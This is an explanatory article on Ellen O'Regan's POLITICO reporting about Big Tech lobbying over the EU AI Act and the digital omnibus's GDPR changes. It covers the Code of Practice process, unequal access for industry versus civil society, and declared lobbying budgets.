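# Ellen O'Regan's reporting on Big Tech lobbying over the EU AI Act

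## Who is Ellen O'Regan, and what was left to lobby over once the AI Act had passed?

Ellen O'Regan is a journalist who covers technology in Europe for POLITICO. In November 2025 she wrote "Brussels knifes privacy to feed the AI boom" and, with her colleague Pieter Haeck, "Brussels is done being the world's digital policeman". Her later work includes "8 in 10 Europeans don't trust US, Chinese firms with data" (2026). The two November articles appeared during a long argument over how far the European Union should soften its rules on AI and personal data. Companies, governments and campaigners continued that argument well after the EU had adopted the AI Act.

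The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *AI Act*, an overview page by the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. The second level covers high-risk systems, which people use where errors can do serious harm, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Companies may sell these systems only if they meet requirements such as accuracy and robustness. Lighter duties apply to systems such as chatbots and image generators, mainly to make clear that AI is involved. Most other systems carry few or no new duties.

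A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. All their makers have some duties, including one on copyright. The Act treats the most capable models as a possible source of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, so their makers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and keep them secure. The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, oversees this part of the law.

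### Why adoption did not settle the content

The Act states many of these duties too generally for a company's engineers to implement. For example, it requires the maker of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but does not specify which technical steps would meet that requirement. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes how rights-holders then wanted strict technical limits on the use of their works for training, while model makers wanted room to choose their own methods.

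Part of what was left to lobby over was robots.txt, a text file that website owners use to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, which no parliament voted on, promise that their web crawlers will obey the file. Rights-holders object that it was not designed for copyright and gives them too few options. The choice of standard matters commercially to both publishers and AI companies, but rights-holders have not agreed on a replacement. One researcher has listed six other available standards.

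The Act's staggered start dates also left time for argument, since most of its provisions were to take effect months or years after adoption. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, published a report on the EU's lag behind its competitors in innovation. A new Commission then made competitiveness a priority, and its AI action plan of April 2025 included a promise to cut red tape. Marcelin and Apraxine point out that officials now had to turn legal rules into technical ones while also trying to simplify them. Several European industries asked for a pause. In July 2025 the Commission refused to move the legal deadlines, but it was willing to discuss when companies would have to implement the new code for general-purpose models, and suggested the end of that year.

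### The Code of Practice

That code, the Code of Practice, is a voluntary document on how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The Commission chose independent experts, many of them academics, to write it, and they worked in four groups under chairs and vice-chairs. The first round had nearly 1,400 participants. The experts wrote four drafts, and the first three failed to satisfy the people they were consulting. The final version has 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

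The formal way for outsiders to influence the code was to join the drafting process and comment on the drafts. For example, the chairs invited working-group participants and plenary observers to give written feedback on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by 30 March 2025, through a survey sent only to those two groups. Model makers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

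No company has to sign, but declining has drawbacks. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes them for a related code on labelling AI-generated content. A company that doesn't sign has not broken the law, but it must prove its compliance some other way. It may also have to compare its own measures with the code's point by point, and may receive more requests for information from the authorities. Signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply.

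The same arrangement gave the big model makers leverage that nobody else in the process had. Publishers and privacy groups could criticise the text, but the model makers could also refuse to sign it, and everyone involved knew that a voluntary code without the main companies' signatures would be of limited use to the Commission. Marcelin and Apraxine call the signatures of all the major providers an important step in putting the Act into effect. Meta, which makes the Llama models, refused to sign.

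### Guidelines

Guidelines are non-binding documents in which the Commission explains how it interprets the law. Its own staff draft them. Early ones covered the banned practices and the definition of an "AI system", which determines whether a piece of software falls under the Act.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the code on AI-generated content contains practical measures for marking and labelling, while the guidelines interpret the law, including which companies, systems and kinds of content the rules cover. A company that dislikes a measure in the code may therefore do better to argue for guidelines that exclude its product from the duty.

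Outsiders usually give their views through a public consultation, and they can also ask officials for a meeting. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reported that the Commission held a consultation on the transparency guidelines in May 2026. Courts do not have to follow the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. But few companies can wait years for a judgment before they launch a product, so in practice the guidelines have more influence than their legal status suggests.

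### Implementing acts

An implementing act is a binding Commission measure that sets out how to apply an existing EU law. The Commission writes the draft and often asks the public for comments. Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, noted in December 2025 that it was seeking comments on the rules for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised settings in which companies can test AI systems. A committee of experts from the member states then votes on the draft and can reject it by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament has no vote at this stage. Anyone who wants to change an implementing act has to persuade the Commission or enough national governments.

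This instrument also gives the Commission a way to extend a voluntary code beyond the companies that signed it. Under Article 56(6) of the Act, in its 2024 wording, the process begins with an assessment. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, examine whether the code covers the duties in the law, and publish their conclusion. They did so for the Code of Practice on 1 August 2025. The Commission may then propose an implementing act that approves the code, and the member-state committee votes on it. If the act goes through, the code acquires "a general validity within the Union". (The EU has since simplified the assessment: the Commission now gives a single opinion after consulting the Board.)

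Article 56(6) does not define "general validity", so it is unclear whether an approved code would strictly bind a company that had refused to sign it. At a minimum, authorities would probably use an approved code as the standard for every model maker in the EU.

Article 56(9) of the Act, again in the 2024 wording, also let the Commission write common rules itself, by implementing act, if the experts had not finished a code by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. That limited how hard a company could sensibly push against the code, because blocking or weakening it might have brought binding rules in place of a voluntary text.

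### Technical standards

Standards do for high-risk systems much of what the Code of Practice does for general-purpose models. A requirement that a system be "accurate" means little to an engineer until somebody specifies how to measure accuracy and what to document. European standards bodies write these specifications at the Commission's request. Using them is voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement in the Act. For most companies, that will be the simplest way to comply.

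Outsiders take part by joining the technical committees, usually through a national standards organisation. The meetings are long and specialised, which favours organisations that can spare an engineer for months at a time. Marcelin and Apraxine expect that within a few years standards will also supplement the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

Outside interests also advise the Commission and the Board through one standing body, the AI Act Advisory Forum. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), members elected two co-chairs at the Forum's meeting of 16 November 2026, one for commercial views, from the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, and one for non-commercial views, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe.

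### The digital omnibus

Codes, guidelines, implementing acts and standards cannot remove a duty from the Act or move a deadline it sets. The EU has to amend the Act to do either. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. The package contained two proposals, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), another briefing from the Parliament's research service. One covered data and cybersecurity rules, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the other covered AI.

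An omnibus goes through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, which the Parliament and the Council, representing the national governments, amend and must agree on. Lobbyists and campaigners can therefore try to influence elected members and ministers as well as Commission officials, and any change they win in the law outlasts one in a guideline.

The AI half became law in July 2026. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Parliament and the Council justify the changes partly on the grounds that standards for high-risk systems arrived late and national authorities were slow to be set up, which had made compliance harder than expected. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules and narrowed one of the definitions that bring a system under them. But they also banned AI systems that generate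 non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and gave the AI Office more power to supervise and inspect.

The amendments also created new things to lobby over. The Commission can now limit the AI Act requirements that apply to a product if a product-safety law already gives equal protection. It does this through delegated acts, which are binding measures that either the Parliament or the Council can block. Each sector with its own safety law now has a reason to argue that its rules are equivalent.

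### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline for the Code of Practice passes with no final text |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the digital omnibus |
| July 2026 | The AI part of the omnibus becomes law |
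| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose duties begin |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys |

The Code came out ten weeks late, which left model makers about three weeks to study it before their duties began. They then had a year before the Commission could penalise them. By November 2026 enforcement was under way, and Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

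The last two dates in the table are the postponed ones. The omnibus delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by sixteen months from the original date of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products by a year. *AI Act on track to be formally adopted*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird from before the Act's final adoption, listed some high-risk requirements as starting 36 months after entry into force, which would have been August 2027.

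### The parties

- CCIA Europe, the European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represents large technology companies, among them Google, Meta and Amazon. Niestadt records that it considered the delay to the high-risk rules necessary.
- DigitalEurope is a trade association for the wider digital industry. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, cites its estimate that complying with cybersecurity rules alone costs businesses at least €60 billion a year.
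- The US model makers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build most of the models that the general-purpose rules were written for. They also lobby in their own names.
- Mistral, a Paris company, is the best-known European maker of such models. European firms share many of the Americans' complaints about cost, but some want other things too: the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, asked for public buyers to favour European suppliers.
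- Digital rights groups such as Access Now, with the consumer organisation BEUC and human rights groups, mostly opposed reopening the laws. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to "simplify" tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) describes simplification as deregulation that is likely to benefit business.
- The academics and other independent experts who drafted the Code of Practice had to produce a text that the companies would sign and that the AI Office and the member states would judge adequate.

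## What did O'Regan report?

O'Regan published two relevant articles in November 2025. The first, based on leaked drafts of the digital omnibus, appeared nine days before the Commission published the package. The second, written with Haeck, appeared six days after the package and covered the EU's place in the world as a maker of technology rules. Her 2026 article on data and trust is about public opinion. There is no confirmed article by O'Regan on the Code of Practice, the guidelines or implementing acts. Haeck alone wrote POLITICO's May 2025 explainer on the Code's missed deadline.

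### "Brussels knifes privacy to feed the AI boom"

O'Regan reported, using draft documents obtained by POLITICO, that the Commission's planned changes to the GDPR went much further than the "targeted" changes officials had described, and that AI developers stood to benefit. *EU Prepares to Overhaul Privacy Rules to Speed AI Growth*, a summary of her article on Techstrong.ai, notes that people in EU technology policy had long considered the GDPR untouchable. Datamation's *EU Loosens Privacy Rules to Fuel AI Boom* (2025) highlights new exceptions in the drafts that would make it easier for companies to collect and process personal data for AI.

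The article is about privacy law, not the duties in the AI Act. The GDPR covers any organisation that handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI, and national data protection authorities enforce it. Even if a model maker got every change in the drafts, it would still have to evaluate its models and keep them secure under the AI Act.

**Sensitive data.** The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies may not process these unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This makes training a large model difficult, because a copy of the open web will contain patients' forum posts and people's party memberships, and the developer can't ask each person for permission.

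The drafts added an exception for developing and operating AI. The Commission kept it in the published proposal, with conditions. A company would have to try to keep sensitive data out, and delete any that it found in its training data or its model. If deletion took disproportionate effort, the company could leave the data there but would have to stop it from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. A second exception would allow biometric identity checks, such as face scans, where the person keeps control of the data.

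The drafts also narrowed the special categories to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. A record of someone's HIV diagnosis would have kept its protection, but a list of purchases from which a company could guess the diagnosis might have lost it. The Commission left this change out of the published proposal.

**The definition of personal data.** Under the GDPR, personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person. Lawyers have long disagreed about who must be able to identify the person. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key, and sends the records to an AI developer that has no realistic way to identify the patients. On a strict reading, the records are still personal data when the developer holds them, because the hospital can identify the patients. Under the Commission's plan, they would be personal data only for the hospital,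 and the developer could use them without following the GDPR.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, however, the Commission said that if the developer passed the records to someone who could identify the patients, that recipient would have to treat the records as personal data. Anna Flanagan, a lawyer at the firm, thought the change could be "a game-changer" for businesses that handle coded or aggregated data and cannot identify the people in it. She expected cloud providers and AI developers to be among those with fewer obligations.

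In support, the Commission could cite a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. But judges could still rule differently in a case with different facts, while a new sentence in the GDPR's definition of personal data would apply to everyone at once, including advertising companies that track people by device number and never learn their names. Each company would also be the first to judge whether it could identify people, and a regulator that disagreed would have to show that the company had the means to do so.

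**Training without consent.** A company can use ordinary personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh. In December 2024 Europe's data protection authorities accepted that AI developers could rely on this ground in some cases. The omnibus would write it into law. According to The Record's *European Commission ‘simplification’ proposal would weaken GDPR, AI regulations*, companies could then train AI on personal data without prior consent in most circumstances. People would have a right to object, but they could use it only if they knew a company had their data, and few would know if the data came from a copy of the web.

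**The missing impact assessment.** O'Regan also reported that the plans came without an impact assessment, the study in which the Commission compares options for a new law and estimates their costs and effects, including those on fundamental rights. The Commission's own rules normally call for one when a proposal will have significant effects, so it mattered whether the changes were really "targeted". The Commission could reasonably skip the study for technical adjustments, but if the changes were as large as the drafts suggested, it was reopening the EU's main privacy law without having worked out who would gain and lose.

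That gap was still open months later. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the Commission's estimates of cost savings simplistic and one-sided, and points out that members of the European Parliament could still ask for an impact assessment of the data half. The think tank also doubts that European firms would benefit much, because foreign companies dominate many of these markets and looser rules may strengthen them further. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) calls the omnibus a constructive attempt to update the law, but also wants lawmakers to clarify the text and make sure that the changes don't hurt smaller businesses. Those businesses could lose ground because permission to train on personal data is worth most to companies that already have hundreds of millions of users.

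### The people she quoted

The article sets three critics against one supporter.

- Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green politician, was the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the GDPR.
- Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, founded the privacy group noyb. His lawsuits brought down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States.
- Markéta Gregorová is a Czech Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, where she sits with the Greens.
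- Aura Salla, the supporter, is a Finnish centre-right member of the Parliament who once led Meta's Brussels lobbying office.

Noyb also put its case to other outlets. In The Brussels Times' *Secret EU plans to allow Big Tech to train AI*, the group accuses the Commission of giving companies like Google, Meta and OpenAI free rein to collect Europeans' personal data for training. "Free rein" overstates the proposal as published, which includes a duty to delete sensitive data and a right to object. How far it overstates depends on what counts as disproportionate effort, since a developer whose model has learned from billions of pages could argue that almost any deletion qualifies.

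Opinion in the Parliament was not split three to one against the package. Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reports that the centre-right EPP, Salla's group and the largest in the chamber, welcomed the package and hoped to adopt it quickly. The Socialists, the Greens and The Left planned to reject it, and the liberal group Renew was divided. The lobby group CCIA Europe supported the proposals but asked for a "more ambitious, all-encompassing review", so large technology companies evidently did not think they had got everything they wanted.

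### What became of the plans

The GDPR changes have moved more slowly than the AI half of the omnibus, which is already law. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes that position as simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting.

The governments rejected the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the GDPR's existing wording and added an amendment with standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). They still want to make AI training easier, and will negotiate this with the Parliament. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), summarises the governments' position as weaker privacy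 and the release of personal data for AI.

Another leak came from the Council. It was a paper by the Irish government, which chaired the talks in the second half of 2026. In *KI*, noyb calls the Irish plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and says it puts AI companies' pursuit of profit ahead of fundamental rights. By then, noyb was criticizing the member states as much as the Commission.

These later texts largely confirm O'Regan's article. The Commission did propose an AI exception for sensitive data and a narrower definition of personal data, and "targeted" was a poor description of either. But the Commission itself dropped one of the drafted changes within days, and the governments rejected another eleven months later.

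### "Brussels is done being the world's digital policeman"

The title of this second article, by Haeck and O'Regan, sums up its argument that the EU is giving up its role as the authority that polices technology for the rest of the world. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* attributes a similar verdict to POLITICO, that the omnibus meant the end of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. A global company that has to follow strict rules to sell to some 450 million Europeans often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere, and other governments then copy the rules into their own laws. The GDPR is the usual example, so a Commission proposal to loosen it was a natural time to declare the effect over.

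The idea that Brussels had changed direction was well supported. *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a "course correction" less than a decade after the GDPR became law. It attributes the change to worries about competitiveness, the Draghi report, and pressure from the United States and China.

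"Done" is an overstatement, though. In November 2025 the omnibus was only a proposal, and the governments have since refused to change the definition on which the whole GDPR rests. The Commission also went on to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents under the AI Act, which suggests it has not stopped policing foreign technology companies.

### Haeck's reporting on the Code of Practice

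POLITICO's coverage of the AI Act's own rules is mainly by Haeck. His May 2025 explainer covered the Code's delay while the Code was still being drafted, so he could not judge how it would turn out.

Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’*, from the same period, reports that the delay followed numerous criticisms of the drafts and an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies, which several associations and non-profit groups had denounced. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* relays reports that the US government had also pressed the Commission over the Code. In the same issue, an AI Office official describes American companies as "very proactive" in the drafting and says their attitude had not changed under the Trump administration. The official meant this as reassurance, but it is equally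 consistent with lobbying, since companies that want to change a text have good reason to take part in drafting it.

Haeck kept covering the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* credits him with a 2026 report on a failed round of talks about delaying the Act, in which the Parliament and the governments could not agree on machinery and medical devices.

### Leaks and quotations as evidence of influence

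A leaked draft is strong evidence of what officials were considering at the time, and anyone can compare it with the published text to see what changed. It does not usually show who asked for a particular sentence. The drafts O'Regan reported on showed that AI developers would benefit from the GDPR changes, but this does not prove that the developers requested them.

The pressure for these changes came from several directions, so it is hard to single out one cause. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups that is critical of the omnibus, says it came from European governments as well as Big Tech. Germany had proposed its own plan to simplify data protection law. Draghi had blamed the GDPR for holding back European AI, and the Court of Justice had just given the Commission an argument for a narrower definition. Lobbying may also have mattered. To show that it did, a reporter would need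 evidence such as a company's position paper that predates the draft and shares its wording, or a record of a meeting at which officials agreed to a request.

Leaks can also affect the events they reveal. After the drafts leaked, the Commission dropped its narrower version of the special categories. The outcry may have caused this, or the Commission's lawyers may have already objected. Comparing the leaked and later versions can't show which.

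The backgrounds of the people O'Regan quotes matter. Readers should know about Salla's old job, but it doesn't prove that Meta had any part in her support for the changes in 2025. Many in her political group held the same view without ever having worked for a technology company. Her opponents also had something at stake, since Albrecht helped write the law and Schrems has built his career on enforcing it.

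EDRi cites O'Regan's article, and Techstrong.ai and Datamation retell it, so none of them adds independent support for what was in the drafts. Better confirmation came from the other newsrooms that reported on the leaked documents and, on 19 November, from the Commission's own proposal.

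## Did industry get better access than civil society and academics?

Industry got better access by most available measures. The makers of general-purpose models had workshops with the drafters of the Code of Practice that other participants could not attend. Companies also made up most of the attendees at the meetings where the Commission prepared the digital omnibus. People still disagree about whether this was unfair, because the model makers were a small minority in the Code process and were the ones who would have to apply the Code.

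### How outsiders took part in the Code

Drafting began in September 2024, and anyone who wanted to take part first had to apply to the AI Office. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that more than 1,000 parties expressed interest and that the Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* gives about 1,000 participants, and the European Parliament's briefing gives nearly 1,400 for the first round. The figures probably differ because some count people and others count organisations.

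One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with systemic risk. The thirteen experts in charge wrote a draft, participants sent written comments, and the experts wrote the next version. After three rounds of comments, the last at the end of March 2025, the experts wrote the final text in private.

Participants also attended online plenaries and working-group meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that they could respond to other speakers only with emojis.

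Model makers could do all of this and also had their own workshops with the working group chairs. The organisers had promised to share the minutes of those workshops, but other participants never received them, according to people involved.

Academics had very unequal access. Those among the thirteen experts wrote the text, while the others had their microphones muted, as the campaign groups did.

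### The April 2025 study

*Coded for Privileged Access* is a joint study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. They interviewed insiders, some of them anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Microsoft and Google had sent to national governments. Most of the people they quote on the drafting come from rights groups, authors' organisations and other non-profits. The study includes no model maker's account of the workshops.

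The reported list of workshop invitees included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon. Civil society had long asked for its own workshop and got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest says the organisers told those present that only minor changes were still possible. The timing matters more than the number of workshops, because participants can affect how a text is organised early on but can mostly just adjust its wording later.

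Participants also faced short deadlines and sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The third draft came nearly a month late and without warning. A large company can put more staff on an unexpected draft, but many non-profits had only one or two people following the whole process. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

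The study also raises questions about the consultants who helped the AI Office. The Commission had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. All three had ties to model makers:

- Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the Office.
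- Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- CEPS had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. The study gives no example of a consultant slanting a summary. Wavestone would not discuss its tasks, and the other two did not reply.

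Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Euronews that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That fairly describes the plenaries and written comments, but not the workshops. The Commission could have made a better case by openly defending the workshops. Model makers know which tests are feasible, and drafters who never asked them might have produced a code that nobody could follow. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all.

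### Were the model makers outnumbered?

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. CCIA Europe, the trade association, made the same argument, saying that model providers were only 5% of the participants.

The number is plausible. If fifteen companies made up nearly half of the workshop invitees, a little over 30 were invited. That is about 3% of 1,000 participants, or 8% of the nearly 400 approved organisations.

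But a group can be a small share of all participants and still have very good access. Suppose a plenary and a provider workshop each last two hours, and everyone gets equal time. With 1,000 people in the plenary, each gets about 7 seconds. With 32 companies in the workshop, each gets almost 4 minutes, roughly thirty times as much, in addition to its 7 seconds in the plenary. Real meetings don't divide time equally, and the chairs would have used much of it, but a group that makes up 5% of the plenary can still be the only outsiders in the workshop.

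Google had a point about the plenaries. Slido ranked questions by votes, so the model makers could not have got theirs to the top if publishers and rights groups had voted together. But the model makers needed those votes less than anyone else, because they could ask the chairs their questions in the workshops.

CCIA's percentage doesn't show who was in which meeting, and the study's count of fifteen companies doesn't show how many of them came, how long the workshops lasted or what the chairs changed afterwards. Neither figure covers private meetings, which may have mattered more towards the end. In a June 2025 opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that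 year, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit focused on AI governance. The article gives no dates for the meetings. If they are right, this was a bigger advantage than the workshops, because the other participants had already sent their last comments and could not see the text the companies were discussing.

### Meetings during the digital omnibus

The most quoted figure from this period is that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business and 16% with non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The news outlet Table.Media did the count, in *Lobby contacts* (2026). Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, credits it to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, but both groups cite Table.Media. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026) splits the 69% into 40% for individual companies and 29% for trade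 associations. The NGO share was 22% in Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president.

Table.Media counted meetings with the Commissioners' cabinets (their personal staffs) in every policy area, so its figure doesn't show who got meetings about AI. It also leaves out meetings with the lower-ranking officials who do much of the drafting. The result can change a good deal depending on which meetings are counted. Table.Media found that 84% of the meetings held by the cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner in charge of simplification, were with business. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?* (2026) gives Corporate Europe Observatory's count for him as 182 out of 184, or 99%.

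The percentages of meetings should also be compared with the number of organisations of each type, since there are more companies than NGOs in Brussels. The EU's lobby register lists over 8,250 companies and trade associations and fewer than 4,750 NGOs. Combined with Table.Media's shares of meetings, these figures suggest that business had about two and a half times as many cabinet meetings per registered organisation as NGOs did. This estimate is rough because many registered organisations never ask for a meeting.

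A separate count in Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) also puts NGOs at 16% of meetings in the current term. In that count, 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access represent corporate interests.

The Commission's "reality checks" are better evidence on the omnibus itself. At these workshops, officials ask "practitioners", mostly companies, which rules cause them trouble. The workshops are not covered by the Commission's standard transparency rules. Commissioners also hold "implementation dialogues" for a similar purpose. The first row below comes from LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), and the others come from The Good Lobby's summary of Corporate Europe Observatory's research.

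| Meetings | Business | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Five reality checks on the digital omnibus | 114 of 138 attendees (83%) | 9 of 138 attendees (7%) |
| 22 reality checks on various subjects | 79% on average | None at eight of them |
| Implementation dialogues on various subjects | 71% | 11% |

According to Soares, the organisers of one reality check used Slido polls to ask which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". Companies are the right people to ask about compliance costs, but rules also have benefits, and the people they protect, such as job applicants rejected by faulty software, were hardly represented there.

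The Commission held an open consultation on the omnibus, and many of the industry positions in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) come from submissions to it. Civil society could also submit written comments, as it could on the Code, but in both cases companies had most of the conversations.

The same study found that Meta had 38 meetings with far-right members of the European Parliament in the current term by January 2026, compared with one in the whole previous term. Some of that increase may come from better disclosure, because the Parliament did not require all members to publish their meetings until late 2023, near the end of the previous term.

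### Lobbying budgets

According to LobbyControl, in June 2026 the 23 biggest spenders in the tech industry declared €73 million a year for lobbying the EU, 58% more than in 2020. That is more than the biggest spenders in finance (€67 million) or energy (€52 million). Meta declared over €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

These totals include only organisations that declare at least €1 million. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the two groups put the whole digital industry's lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. They also estimated that 890 full-time lobbyists were working on tech policy in Brussels. In the first half of 2025 the companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission, often about AI rules and the Code.

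Organisations declare these sums themselves, in broad ranges. The two groups use the bottom of each range and argue that the true figures are probably higher. But after they complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff investigated, and the resulting corrections came to €47.7 million across all industries. About 95% of that was reductions or deleted entries. The groups removed 16 implausible entries from the 2026 list before adding it up, but its totals could still be too high or too low.

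Nobody can properly compare industry's lobbying budgets with civil society's, because since 2021 non-commercial organisations have declared their whole budget instead of what they spend on lobbying. The companies' declarations also don't easily show the effect of money they give to think tanks. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, describes several such think tanks as amplifying the industry's message. One of them, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the suggestion that funding determines its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it had also criticised major technology companies.

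### European companies

In the Code talks, Mistral had the same kind of access as the American model makers, because access to the provider workshops depended on whether a company made models, not where it came from. Mistral and the Finnish company Silo AI both took part, and by the April 2025 study's own figures, more than half of the invited companies were not American. European companies that use AI but don't build large models were left out of the workshops, as were the campaign groups.

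The larger European companies had other ways to reach the Commission. In 2025 ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, joined Mistral and more than 40 other companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to OODA Loop's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral ask EU to delay start of AI Act rules*. Earlier that year Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said that Europe's key problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. Nemitz and Oueslati quote him against the American companies, but he also signed the letter, which makes it awkward to cite him in support of strict rules.

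The Stack reported that Mensch and six other chief executives met von der Leyen in the spring of 2026 to discuss technology legislation. They also published a joint article complaining that Europe was "still debating regulation". In June they formed a permanent group, European Tech Creators. *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (Stan, 2026) describes it as having a direct line to the Commission president. Its members are Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens, which together employ close to a million people. They want the EU to cut rules faster and make it easier for European companies to merge. The American companies share an interest in cutting rules, but the mergers are meant to create European rivals to them.

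On 2 December 2026 the group, now eight companies with BMW among them, pledged to speed up AI development in Europe, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). European industry also had good access before the group existed. In Table.Media's count for 2025, American companies had more cabinet meetings than those of any other country, but Airbus had the most of any single company.

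Another link to European industry is Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission appointed special envoy for industrial AI in June 2026. He has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens and was once co-chief executive of SAP. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) covered the objections to his appointment. In November he presented his plans to increase industry's use of AI to the AI Board.

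### The AI Act Advisory Forum

Commercial and non-commercial members share the leadership of the AI Act Advisory Forum equally. In November 2026, members elected two co-chairs for two-year terms, Catarina Santos Nunes for the commercial side and Laura Lázaro Cabrera for the non-commercial side. At the same meeting, Uuk reports, members adopted rules of procedure and the AI Office briefed them on its enforcement work. Independent experts have a separate body, the Scientific Panel, whose leaders attended to discuss how the two bodies could work together.

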